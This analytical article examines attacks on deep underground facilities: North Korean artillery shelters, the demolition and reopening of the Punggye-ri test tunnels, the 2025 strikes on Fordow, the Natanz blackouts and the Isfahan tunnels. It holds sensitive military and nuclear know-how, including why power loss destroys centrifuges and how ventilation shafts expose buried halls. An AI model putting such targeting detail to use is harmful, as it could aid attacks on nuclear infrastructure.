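In the model, a disabled shelter stays out of the fight, and the battle is nearly over within 90 minutes, too soon for a crew to dig out. In a longer war, repair would matter. Heilig warned that underground positions take few resources to repair and reoccupy, citing the Pacific island of Peleliu in 1944, where Japanese soldiers quickly rebuilt tunnels that US Marines had listed as destroyed. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that North Korea has supplies for two or three months of fighting, so a crew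 that digs out after a day may still have plenty to fire. But by then most of Seoul's people would be under cover and allied aircraft would be hunting for guns. Closing a shelter for one day can therefore deprive the North of much more than a day's shelling.

In the same model, more than 2,000 of the 2,600 deaths occur almost immediately, before the allies fire, so only blocking or destroying the shelters beforehand prevents most of them. In the pre-emptive case, bombers and ships launch about 650 cruise missiles at the sites, and deaths fall by nearly three-quarters. Anderson and Press see a pre-emptive strike as both an opportunity and a danger. It gives up any chance of a peaceful end to the crisis, and China might mistake the missiles for an attack on itself. If the North's front line collapsed within hours, its leaders might turn to nuclear weapons.

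### South Korea's own missiles

South Korea has built a missile for this job, the Korea Tactical Surface-to-Surface Missile (KTSSM). Arms Control Wonk's *KTSSMing Them Softly* reports that South Korea built launch sites for more than 300 of them at three northern bases in 2024 and finished the last by January 2025. The article identifies the first base from an official photograph and counts launch bays in satellite images of the construction. It finds 38 bays with room for eight missiles each, or 304 in total. That is the sites' capacity, so the number of missiles deployed there would be lower if some bays were empty.

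By Anderson and Press's figures, roughly 280 to 400 buried shelters are within range of Seoul, so 304 missiles would be about one per shelter. That would make the KTSSM a plausible weapon against the shelters that ordinary rockets can't penetrate. The basic version has a range of 180 kilometres, so it can reach the artillery from bases beyond the range of the North's guns.

The launchers are in fixed concrete buildings above ground, close together and within range of the North's nuclear-capable missiles. The Arms Control Wonk researchers concluded that South Korea most likely intends to fire first, citing the chairman of its joint chiefs of staff, who said the missiles gave the South the ability to "proactively respond". Shin Seung-ki of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses denied this and said the missiles were for use after deterrence had failed. Fixed launchers save time, which matters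 against artillery. They also put pressure on both governments to shoot early, since by waiting South Korea could lose its missiles and the North its guns.

The Hyunmoo-5 is a much larger ballistic missile, meant to threaten underground command posts. South Korea first paraded it on 1 October 2024, and in October 2025 Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said deployment would begin at the end of the year. Press reports put its warhead at about eight tonnes, a little more than half the weight of the American GBU-57 bomb, which itself can't reach a deep hall in rock. A ballistic missile can arrive faster than a bomb, but the speed limit on penetrators still applies. Against a command post under hundreds of metres of granite, the Hyunmoo-5 is therefore probably also a weapon for portals, shafts and whatever is just behind them.

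### Blowing up Punggye-ri

The nuclear test site at Punggye-ri, in the north-eastern mountains, is an actual case of closure and repair. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in Tunnel 1 in 2006 and then abandoned that tunnel. It carried out five more tests through Tunnel 2 between 2009 and 2017, the last under about 800 metres of overburden. It had also dug Tunnels 3 and 4 but not used them.

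In April 2018, before Kim Jong Un's summit with President Trump, the ruling party suspended nuclear testing. On 24 May, North Korean engineers blew up Tunnels 2, 3 and 4 at the Punggye-ri test site while foreign journalists watched. *The Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destroyed* (2018), published by 38North, a website that studies North Korea by satellite, compared images from before and after. The engineers had wrecked all three portals, the main administrative buildings and a building that 38 North had earlier identified as housing ventilation compressors. They left the headquarters and several barracks standing, which could shorten the time needed to resume testing.

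North Korea said it had collapsed all the tunnels and completely closed the entrances, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Reports Nuclear Test Site Closure*. A South Korean reporter at the scene, quoted by The Korea Times (2018), saw no sinking of the ground and said, "Only the entrance parts collapsed." The North Koreans had shown the visitors a map with three explosive charges in each tunnel, one at the mouth and two farther in, all closer to the entrance than any branch leading to the test chambers.

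Two forecasts from that time let us check what outsiders understood. The day after the demolition, the Institute for Science and International Security (2018) wrote that North Korea could probably resume testing after "some weeks or months of work". In June, 38 North's *More Potential Questions About the Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destruction* (2018) concluded that the branches were probably intact. It predicted that getting back in would require major digging, which satellites would almost certainly detect.

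The analysts were less sure of the layout, even with North Korea's own map. The heap of excavated rock, or spoil, that had built up outside Tunnel 2 since 2013 was much larger than the heap outside Tunnel 4, although the map showed Tunnel 4 as longer than the sections of Tunnel 2 dug in those years. 38 North suspected that North Korea had dug more than it admitted.

### Digging back in

The site was almost idle for the next three and a half years. The Open Nuclear Network's *Developments at the DPRK's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site since December 2021* reported that satellite images from that month showed what looked like snow clearance around the old administrative area. In January 2022 the party leadership said it would consider restarting the activities it had suspended. The first new building near Tunnel 3 went up between late February and early March, according to CSIS's *Punggye-ri Update*.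 An image from 4 March also showed piles of logs, which crews at the site had previously used to build and support tunnels.

South Korean officials said the crews first tried to restore the old entrance, then abruptly stopped and began cutting a "shortcut" into the side of the tunnel. In late March the officials thought the shortcut could restore the tunnel within a month. The Open Nuclear Network's *Developments at the DPRK's Punggye-Ri Nuclear Test Site* noted in a follow-up that a newly uncovered entrance and fresh spoil were visible by 6 April. On 26 April rubble from 2018 still covered the old entrance, and 38 North's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022) found no sign that anyone was trying to clear it.

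Progress was hard to measure from above because the spoil heaps stayed small. 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022) reported in May that crews had been spreading the rock on nearby roads, probably to strengthen them. After examining an image from 17 May, CSIS thought that three months of work had brought the tunnel close to completion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, dated the start of digging to early March and judged the work "possibly completed by May 2022", in a September report quoted by Voice of America's Korean service.

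Reopening the entrance therefore took about two or three months. The Institute for Science and International Security had been right about how long it would take, and 38 North about how visible it would be. Kim chose to wait nearly four years after the demolition before digging, so the delay is little indication of how hard the tunnel was to reopen.

The IAEA saw no extensive work at Tunnel 3 that summer, according to the Asia News Network's *North Korea continues to run, expand uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*. The crews were repairing the road to Tunnel 4, parts of which had washed away. They began in June, stopped for several weeks and resumed in late August. In November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the site "remains ready to support testing", as Byunghee Park of Asia Economy reported. He made that judgement from outside, since no inspector had gone in to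 see what the explosions had done to the tunnel beyond the entrance.

### What a three-month repair means

Bombing might close a tunnel for more or less time than this. The North Korean engineers could walk into the tunnels, set charges in the walls and place more explosives deep inside, which no bomber can do. But their government might have wanted the tunnels back, and they put the charges where the explosions would probably spare the branches. The repair crews also dug in peacetime, whereas Iran's crews would have to reopen missile bases during a war in 2026.

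The crews left the blocked entrance alone and cut a new one beside it, through ground that 38 North thought gave more stable access. Bombing the old entrance again would not have delayed them unless the explosion also damaged the new one. To keep a tunnel like this shut, an attacker has to find each new opening, and crews can dig one at many places along a long tunnel.

Closing an entrance is useful when repairs take longer than the owner can wait. Three months would be a long closure for a missile base in a Korean war, because the North's supplies are likely to last only about that long. Artillery crews might clear their simpler shelters much sooner, but even a short closure could keep a gun out of the battle Anderson and Press describe, which would be over in less than two hours. For a nuclear test programme that had already paused for years, three months was a minor delay.

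A slower repair gives an attacker more chances to interrupt it. Commercial satellite images showed the logs, new buildings and vehicle tracks at Punggye-ri by early March, weeks before the tunnel was ready. An attacker trying to keep Tunnel 3 closed would have had most of the spring to bomb the new entrance, and would then have had to keep monitoring the mountain for further entrances.

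## Fordow: from discovery to the strike on its ventilation shafts, 2009 to 2025

The best-documented attack on a deep, working plant took place at Fordow, where Iran enriched uranium inside a mountain near the city of Qom. On 22 June 2025, American bombers dropped twelve of their heaviest penetrating bombs on two of its ventilation shafts. Few attackers have known as much about the inside of a mountain, but the damage is still disputed. Iran had not let inspectors back in by 19 November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

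### A plant meant to keep running

An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need less than 5 percent, and bombs use about 90 percent. Iran's main plant, at Natanz, lies under much thinner cover than Fordow.

Iran told the IAEA about Fordow on 21 September 2009. The United States, Britain and France made it public four days later (Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, 2009). A US official said Washington had been tracking the project for years, and that President Obama went public after Iran learned that Western intelligence had found it (International Business Times' *Iran tells IAEA it is building 2nd enrichment plant*).

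By Iran's own account, Fordow was meant to keep operating during a war. In a letter quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran said that Natanz was under threat of attack and that it had therefore set aside one of its protected sites for a "contingency enrichment plant", so that enrichment "shall not be suspended".

IAEA inspectors walked through the whole plant on 26 and 27 October 2009. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges in sixteen cascades, or linked groups. Pipes and cables had been installed, but no centrifuges, and a utilities building held transformers and water chillers. Iran said that Natanz, the plant Fordow was meant to back up, would assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate its equipment.

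The hall is about 80 metres underground and covers some 5,000 square metres, according to CSIS's *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, which Heather Williams wrote shortly before the American strike. A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers barred enrichment there, but Iran resumed it after President Trump withdrew in 2018. By 2025 Fordow was producing uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above what power reactors need.

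Fordow became the model problem because it combined the things that had worried planners since the 1990s. It was a working plant under more rock than a conventional bomb could get through, and Washington badly wanted to be able to stop it. It was also unusually well known from inspectors' visits, satellite images taken during construction, and Iranian drawings. The Tribune's *Assessing satellite images, experts suggest Fordow, Iran's most important nuke site* quotes David Albright, a former inspector, on the drawings, which gave the position of the main halls and came from an archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018. General Curtin had complained in 1997 about having to attack tunnels without blueprints, but at Fordow the attackers had something close to them.

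### Fifteen years and one bomb

Four days after the strike, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described how it was planned. He said that in 2009 an officer of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency was shown photographs of a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. The officer and a colleague studied the site for 15 years. They realised that no existing American weapon could reach the hall, and they worked with industry to develop the GBU-57. Lopez (2025) reported Caine's account for the Pentagon's news service in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site was 15 years in the making*.

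Development of the bomb began in 2004, earlier than that story suggests, after Congress cut off the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, according to Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon Designed Specifically for Iran's Hardened Nuclear* (2025). Boeing received a $30 million contract that November. In a March 2007 test the warhead went 5.9 metres into a block of reinforced concrete, a record at the time and almost exactly the maximum that the Union of Concerned Scientists had thought possible. The U.S. Air Force's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator* (2015) dates the first flight tests to 2008, before the officer entered the vault.

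Fordow changed the later development of the GBU-57 bomb. By 2012 officials doubted that the original version could reach Iran's best-protected sites, and the Pentagon asked Congress for $82 million to improve it. A redesign followed in 2013. The Week's *Why the Pentagon is beefing up its 'bunker buster' bombs* described the new version as meant almost exclusively for Fordow. It also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that American officials had been showing off the bomb's capabilities to the Israelis, perhaps to persuade them not to attack on their own. B-2 bombers dropped test bombs in most years from 2014 to 2017, and a test bomb hit a mock tunnel in 2020. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* says that delays in building realistic targets held up one of the upgrades.

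Even if the bomb could penetrate 200 feet (about 60 metres), as The Week reported, it would stop 20 metres short of the hall, and a second bomb in the same hole would be needed to reach it. At the 7.9 metres that NPR calculated for medium-strength rock, it would take about ten bombs, each starting exactly where the last one stopped. This estimate is crude, because each explosion cracks some of the rock ahead but also drops rubble into the hole. The Air Force had contracted for only 20 of the bombs as of 2015, and CSIS thought in 2025 that about 20 were available. If NPR's figure was closer to the truth, drilling one hole through solid rock to the hall at Fordow would have used about half the stock.

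### The argument in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. It had neither the GBU-57 nor an aircraft able to carry it, so for nine days analysts argued in public over what to do about Fordow.

Williams thought repeated GBU-57 strikes were the best conventional option and would set Iran back decisively, although she did not say for how long. The bombs might not destroy the whole facility, as Rafael Grossi of the IAEA had suggested that there might be further rooms as much as half a mile underground. The United States would also be joining the war, exposing its troops and embassies in the region to retaliation.

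John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, argued for closing the openings, saying "if you can't breathe, you can't enrich uranium." The centrifuges' operators need breathable air and protection from leaks, since uranium gas forms poisonous compounds when it meets moist air. Bolton admitted that Israel would probably have to come back "every couple months", according to the Washington Examiner's *US bunker-buster bomb not the only option to take out Iran Fordow*. North Korean crews needed a similar two or three months to reopen a tunnel at Punggye-ri. Alex Plitsas of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the same newspaper that Israel could entomb the plant on its own but would then have to suppress every attempt to dig it out. He considered this the least attractive choice for that reason.

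The analyst Jonathan Ruhe was more hopeful about a limited attack. The radio station WFIW reported that he thought Israel might be content to set Fordow back "by a year or so", and that its 5,000-pound bombs might do this by knocking out the power or fouling the air. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless Ruhe expected damage to the machines as well as the openings.

Cutting the power might have done that. A centrifuge that loses power suddenly can spin out of control and break, and Williams cited Grossi's judgement that this had probably happened at Natanz days earlier. Fox News' *What are Israel's options if Trump decides against US involvement?* also reported that the loss of power could disable the machines permanently. Most plants can restart when the electricity returns, but a centrifuge plant could need new machines after an outage of a few minutes. That makes power an attractive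 target, but only if the backup supply fails too, and a plant designed for wartime presumably had one. Nobody published an estimate of how long Fordow would stay out of operation.

The remaining option was a ground raid. Israeli commandos had destroyed an underground missile site in western Syria in September 2024, and New Lines Magazine's *The Fordow Conundrum* called a similar raid on Fordow "Plan B". Soldiers inside the hall could wreck it however thick the rock was, and could confirm the damage, which a bomber crew could not. Williams thought sabotage, including a raid, was underappreciated and less likely to widen the war. But Fordow was deeper than the Syrian site, and Iran's army was stronger than Syria's. A successful raid would presumably have stopped the plant for as long as a successful bombing, but again no one estimated how long that would be.

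Robert Einhorn, a former US arms control official, wrote in *Israel strikes Iran what happens next* that most experts believed Iran could rebuild its programme in a year or two even if Fordow and the other critical sites were destroyed. That is not much longer than the delay Ruhe expected from fouling the air, although Einhorn meant the whole programme and Ruhe meant one plant. Diplomacy had produced Fordow's longest stoppage. Under the 2015 agreement, the plant enriched no uranium from January 2016 until November 2019.

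### The strike

In the nine days before the American bombers arrived, Iran filled all six tunnel entrances with rock and sand, and a satellite photographed sixteen dump trucks outside them on 19 June, according to CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*. The War Zone's *Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* pointed out that this would have shielded the plant from a ground raid. Iran also poured concrete caps over the ventilation shafts.

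At about 2:15 a.m. on 22 June, B-2s dropped twelve GBU-57s on Fordow, six at each of two shafts. DefenseScoop's *Joint Chiefs chairman supplies new details about MOP bomb attack* (2025) reports Caine's briefing on the attack. The first bomb at each shaft was meant to remove the concrete cap. The next four were meant to go down the shaft and explode in what Caine called the "mission space", and the sixth was a spare. He said that blast and overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure that an explosion causes, had torn through the open tunnels and destroyed critical equipment. Two more GBU-57s hit Natanz.

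Commercial satellite images support the broad outline, showing six holes in two groups of three. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* concluded that two bombs had entered each hole and, from older construction photos, that the holes were over ventilation shafts. Caine had said that four bombs went down one main shaft on each side, which does not obviously match three holes with two bombs in each. No official has publicly explained the difference.

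### Was this functional defeat?

The two shafts carried air into the plant and exhaust out of it, as Rosenberg noted in *US strike on Iran's Fordow nuclear facility succeeded as planned*. In 1997, Curtin and his deputy had recommended targeting this kind of weak point to shut a facility down by depriving it of air. Caine said the planners instead used the shafts to get explosive force past the rock and into the hall, where it was supposed to destroy the machines. Joseph Rodgers of CSIS called a ventilation shaft "a more direct route" to the core of the plant, in Reader Supported News' *What Satellite Images Reveal About the US Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Sites*.

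The strike was thus an attempt at structural defeat through a surface connection. Fordow's 80 metres of rock gave much less protection wherever there was already a hole in it. This matters to designers of underground plants, who usually treat the overburden and the openings as separate problems, with rock protecting the hall and backups protecting the supplies. A second air shaft makes it harder to cut off a plant's air, but it also gives an attacker a second way in.

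The strike had a functional effect all the same. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso describe both shafts as destroyed and say that Iran would have to repair or rebuild the ventilation before it could use the plant. Even if the blast never reached the centrifuges, and so failed in its main purpose, the loss of Fordow's air supply would have caused some delay. That delay would probably be far shorter than if the centrifuges had been destroyed, since new air shafts need mostly digging and fans, while thousands of new centrifuges need specialised parts that sanctions make hard to import.

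Iran had already sealed the plant before the strike, filling the entrances with earth and covering the shafts with concrete. Shifts could not change, and the ventilation could hardly have worked normally. Whether the centrifuges were still spinning that night is not publicly known, but Fordow was probably idle or close to it. An attack that only blocked the entrances would have had the same effect as Iran's own closure, except that Iran could no longer choose when to reopen. The threat of bombing can evidently stop a plant for a while before any bomb falls, if the owner cares more about the machines than about a few weeks' production.

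### Months, years or obliteration

President Trump announced within hours that the sites had been "completely and totally obliterated". The Defense Intelligence Agency issued its first assessment the next day, and it promptly leaked. But two people familiar with it told the Associated Press that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact and that the programme had lost only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025, *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear*). They added that intelligence officials had warned before the attack that the underground part of Fordow might survive. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the agency's own analysts had low confidence in it, which is normal for work done in a day or two.

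The CIA and Grossi then concluded that the damage was severe, in statements collected in FDD's *U.S. Again Emphasizes Success of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025). However, *Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes Can't Say* (2025) reports that in July a senior official at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency told reporters that the agency did not know whether its bombs had reached the depth they were designed for. When pressed on what "success" meant, the official replied that the bombs had hit the facilities where planned.

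| Date | Who judged | Judgement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Israeli military officials | Fordow substantially damaged, not destroyed | CSIS |
| 23 June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Underground part of Fordow not destroyed; programme set back a few months | Price and colleagues |
| By 26 June 2025 | CIA | Programme severely damaged; several key facilities destroyed, with years needed to rebuild | FDD |
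| By 26 June 2025 | Grossi, IAEA | Fordow's centrifuges no longer operational | FDD |
| Early July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | Programme set back one to two years, probably closer to two | *Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes Can't Say* |
| July 2025 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency official | Bombs struck where intended; depth reached unknown | *Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes Can't Say* |
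| September 2025 | IAEA | Fordow expected to have suffered very significant damage | Albright and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Reuters | All three enrichment plants known to have been working destroyed or badly damaged | Murphy |

The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. The "few months" referred to Iran's nuclear programme as a whole, including its spare centrifuges, trained people and stock of uranium. The CIA's "years" referred to rebuilding particular facilities, and its statement did not name Fordow. Iran could in principle lose Fordow for a decade and still be months from a bomb, if enough machines survived to set up a small plant elsewhere.

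The uranium is the main reason to judge the programme separately from the plant. The IAEA estimated that just before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. With further enrichment, that is enough in theory for about ten bombs, at about 42 kilograms each. Nobody has publicly established how much of it was at Fordow, and some was in tunnels at Isfahan. Vice President Vance argued that this didn't matter much, since uranium is of little use to a country that can neither enrich it further nor turn it into a weapon. His argument fairly describes what stopping a plant can achieve, but it holds only while Iran has no other working plant.

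The evidence favours severe damage at Fordow. The assessment that the centrifuges survived came from one agency in the first two days after the strike. Grossi had less reason than the White House to exaggerate, and by September 2025 he was saying that almost all the sensitive equipment there had been destroyed. He reasoned soundly that centrifuges spin so fast that a violent shock can wreck them, so a bomb can ruin the plant without bringing down the roof. But his inspectors had not been inside, so he was inferring the damage from the force of the attack, as the Americans were.

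### Why nobody can see the damage

The imagery analyst Decker Eveleth told Reuters that Fordow's hall is too deep for satellite images to show how badly the bombs damaged it (Aaj News, *Satellite images indicate severe damage to Fordow*). Such images can show the missing roof of a bombed factory on the surface, but at Fordow they show only a hole a few metres across, with any damage to the hall hidden beneath it.

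To conclude from the hole that the centrifuges were wrecked, an analyst has to establish that the bomb struck the right spot, that it went deep enough, and that the blast reached the hall with enough force to break the machines. Only the first of these is visible from outside. Caine could vouch for it and for the explosions, which the crews of the following bombers saw. He said the assessment of the damage inside rested on "extensive modeling". The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had admitted in 2008 to overrating its progress against buried targets, though its models may well have improved since. But Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear proliferation at the Middlebury Institute in California, observed after the strike that an attack can go precisely to plan and still fail because the planners had the wrong picture of the facility.

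At first, the owner may not know much more than outsiders. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 2 July 2025 that "no one exactly knows what has transpired in Fordow", though he conceded heavy damage. His government had an interest in being vague, but the entrances were blocked, and the statement may have been true. Crews were working around both shafts by late June, according to Ynetnews' *Iran assessing damage in flurry of activity at Fordow*. In July they built roads to the holes and briefly had a crane beside one of them. Albright and colleagues took this to be Iran's own damage assessment. The crews later removed the crane and filled the holes with soil, so that outsiders could see even less.

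Analysts have to rely on indirect signs. A working plant needs deliveries, and Joseph Bermudez, who interprets satellite images for CSIS, said a week after the strike that he would expect more vehicles, and more kinds of vehicle, if Fordow were running. Such signs are good evidence that a plant is idle but poor evidence of why.

Fordow still looked idle a year later. In November 2025 the site was quiet and its entrances were blocked. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that the IAEA saw some activity there by satellite in early 2026 but could not tell what it was for. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the agency had received no information from Iran about the plant and had no access to it. The report does not list Fordow among the sites hit when the war resumed that year. Satellite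 images in July showed no attempt to restore the site, according to CNN's account in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*.

Fordow has gone seventeen months without visible repairs, far longer than the "few months" in the leaked assessment, but the delay does not measure the damage. Iran may have found the hall wrecked, or found it repairable but decided that the United States would only bomb it again. Or it may have lost interest in Fordow. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez 2026) found that Iran was meanwhile building faster than ever before at Pickaxe Mountain, a newer underground site near Natanz. The filled-in holes on the mountainside would look the same in all three cases, but an inspector could tell which was true in an afternoon if Iran cleared an entrance.

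## Natanz and Isfahan: cutting power and blocking entrances

Natanz and Isfahan show the effects of cutting power and blocking entrances more clearly than Fordow, where the Americans destroyed the air shafts while trying to wreck the centrifuges themselves. At Natanz, attackers cut the electricity to underground centrifuge halls in 2021 and again in 2025, and the sudden loss of power probably ruined many of the machines. At Isfahan, an American attack in June 2025 hit the entrances to tunnels that held some of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The uranium is probably unharmed, and Iran itself has since blocked the entrances more firmly.

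### The blackout of April 2021

Natanz, about 250 kilometres south of Tehran, has two large centrifuge halls more than 15 metres underground. On 10 April 2021 technicians there started a small batch of new, more efficient centrifuges, and the next day the whole complex lost power.

The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021) collects conflicting accounts of what happened. Iranian officials first said there was no damage. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy agency, then conceded from a hospital bed that a "small explosion" had damaged parts of the site. He had fallen seven metres into a hole while visiting the plant. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, thought the hole was a bad sign because nuclear installations do not normally have places where a visitor can fall that far.

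Israeli media blamed a cyberattack for the Natanz blackout but gave no sources, according to PBS NewsHour's *'Suspicious' blackout strikes Iran's Natanz nuclear site* (2021). American and Israeli intelligence officials told the New York Times that Israel had arranged an explosion, which destroyed the internal power system feeding the underground centrifuges (Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman, *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage*, 2021). The explosion is better supported because Iran acknowledged one, although a cyberattack could have helped by disabling the backup power.

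Natanz had its own grid and an emergency supply. David Albright, the former inspector, told The Intercept that the emergency system was deep inside the plant, would start as soon as outside power failed, and could keep the centrifuges spinning for "quite a while". Cutting only the main supply would therefore have achieved little. Kamalvandi said the emergency supply had also failed, which made the blackout dangerous to the machines.

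### Why a centrifuge cannot just stop

A centrifuge's rotor is a thin tube that spins more than a thousand times a second inside an aluminium casing, a few millimetres from the wall. Like any long, thin object, the rotor has natural frequencies at which it bends back and forth. When it spins at a speed that matches one of them, each turn adds to the wobble, as a well-timed push adds to a swing's motion.

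Iran's centrifuges run faster than some of these critical speeds, so their rotors have to pass through those speeds again as they slow down. Albright said operators slow the IR-1, Iran's oldest and most common model, in stages, letting it settle at each one. They do this with frequency converters, which set the centrifuges' speed by regulating their power. The Stuxnet computer virus broke centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010 by interfering with the same converters.

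When all power fails, the operators can no longer control how a centrifuge's rotor slows down. At a critical speed, the rotor may shake until it scrapes the casing and flies apart. Albright said of the breaking machines, "They would hear it all through the plant."

The damage can also spread, because centrifuges in a cascade share the pipes that carry uranium gas from one machine to the next. Heinonen warned that fragments and metal dust in those pipes could break more centrifuges. The pipes are too narrow to clean easily, so crews have to replace them.

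This disrupted enrichment for much longer than the power was out. The head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said parts of the plant were running on emergency power the next day. But the intelligence officials thought Iran would need at least nine months to return to its earlier rate of enrichment. Heinonen estimated that replacing a custom-built transformer would take only a few weeks, and that rebuilding the cascades would take longer.

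He also thought Iran could recover faster by abandoning the damaged cascades and building new ones in an empty part of the hall with the IR-2m, a model about four times as productive as the IR-1. By his figures, 1,500 IR-2ms would match the 6,000 IR-1s that Iran had at Natanz, and Iran could install them in six months if it had all the parts.

How long a centrifuge plant stops producing after a power cut depends mainly on whether backup power takes over at once. If it doesn't, the owner can lose half a year of production even if the electricity is back by the evening.

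Public accounts still don't establish how many centrifuges broke in 2021. Salehi, who had every reason to play down the damage, said that only IR-1s had suffered and that enrichment "has not stopped". The officials predicting nine months had reason to exaggerate. Even the plant's engineers could not have known at first, because technicians have to open a centrifuge's casing to see the broken parts.

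Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would start enriching uranium to 60 percent, three times its previous maximum. It may have wanted a stronger position in the talks on reviving the 2015 agreement, which had just opened in Vienna. Iran enriched the uranium that later went into the Isfahan tunnels as a result of this decision. Iran probably lost a good deal of production to the sabotage, but its response brought it closer to a bomb than the lost production would have.

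### The same target from the air

Israel attacked the power supply at Natanz again on 13 June 2025, this time with aircraft. The strike destroyed an electrical substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply and the backup generators, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025). The strike also destroyed the above-ground part of a smaller on-site plant that was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

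On 16 June, Grossi told the agency's board that there was no sign of a physical attack on the underground hall but that the loss of power "may have damaged" the centrifuges. Later that day he told the BBC that they had "in great probability" been severely damaged, if not destroyed altogether (BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025)). Free Malaysia Today's *IAEA chief says most machines at Iran’s top nuclear site likely destroyed* (2025) put the number of machines at about 15,000.

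No inspector had been inside since the attack. Grossi could see from satellite images that the electrical buildings were gone, and he knew from years of inspections what the halls contained and how centrifuges behave when they lose power. This gave him good reason to expect heavy losses, as did the events of 2021. But the images could not show whether batteries inside the halls had given the operators time to slow the machines, or whether the operators had begun shutting them down before the attack. If either happened, many centrifuges could have survived.

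Within days the case became harder to interpret. The Israeli military had said it had also damaged the underground hall, but had offered no evidence. By 19 June the IAEA had studied more satellite images and found signs of direct impacts on the halls. Three days later the United States dropped two GBU-57s on Natanz, and the IAEA (2025) identified two holes above the halls where Iran had enriched and stored uranium. If inspectors eventually find thousands of broken rotors, they may struggle to tell how many broke in the power cut and how many in the bombing.

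The 2021 blackout is therefore the better evidence that losing power can ruin centrifuges in a hall that no bomb has hit. The 2025 strike shows that backup power is easier to attack when it is at the surface. In 2021 someone had to disable an emergency power system that, according to Albright, was deep inside the plant, whereas in 2025 Israel could destroy generators from the air on the first day of the war, though Iran may still have had other backup power underground. Generators are easier to run at the surface, but one raid can then destroy both the generators and the power line they back up.

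Israel also attacked Iran's ability to replace its lost centrifuges. On 18 June the IAEA reported hits on two centrifuge workshops. At a research centre in Tehran, Israel had struck a building where Iran made and tested rotors for its advanced centrifuges, and at Karaj it had destroyed two buildings where Iran made other components. Heinonen's 2021 shortcut assumed that Iran could obtain enough new centrifuges. Without the workshops, six months would probably be too optimistic. Iran may have had a stock of finished machines, but the IAEA can't tell because Iran had barred it from the workshops since February 2021.

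Repair crews at Natanz would also have to work in a contaminated hall. The IAEA reported radioactive and chemical contamination inside the plant but none outside. Workers would need respirators, which would slow them down but not stop them.

When the United States and Israel resumed their war with Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck Natanz again. By 3 March the IAEA had seen damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant, and The New Arab's *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran's Natanz plant were bombed* reported that the agency expected no radiological effects. If the underground halls were already in ruins, there was little production left to stop. The attackers may have wanted to keep Iran from salvaging equipment or uranium, or they may have been less certain that the halls were destroyed than their governments had claimed.

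### What was behind the doors at Isfahan

At Isfahan, Iran turned uranium ore concentrate into gas for its centrifuges and made reactor fuel. Most of the factories stand in the open, next to a mountain with a tunnel complex inside. Israel damaged four surface buildings on 13 June 2025, and Grossi said afterwards that the underground spaces seemed unaffected.

The Americans attacked the Isfahan complex on 22 June, during the raid on Fordow and Natanz. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'* reported that they used cruise missiles at Isfahan; at Natanz they used ground-penetrating bombs. Grossi told the UN Security Council that the Isfahan attack appeared to have hit the entrances to tunnels used for storing enriched uranium. According to CNN, General Caine told senators at a closed briefing a few days later that the United States had not used the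 GBU-57 there because the tunnels were too deep for it to work. Fordow had ventilation shafts that led towards the hall, but no official has publicly mentioned anything similar at Isfahan. The attackers could not reach the storage rooms, so they hit the entrances, much as Curtin had advised in 1997.

On 27 February 2026, the IAEA reported for the first time where Iran had kept its 60 percent uranium, naming the Isfahan tunnels as one of the places (The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says* (2026)). The agency estimates that the tunnels held about 200 of Iran's 440.9 kilograms, nearly enough for five bombs after further enrichment. Al Jazeera's *IAEA urges Iran to allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) described the tunnels as holding most of Iran's highly enriched uranium. That could be true if it includes the uranium enriched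 to 20 percent that was also stored there, which counts as highly enriched, but the estimated 200 kilograms is only about 45 percent of the 60 percent material.

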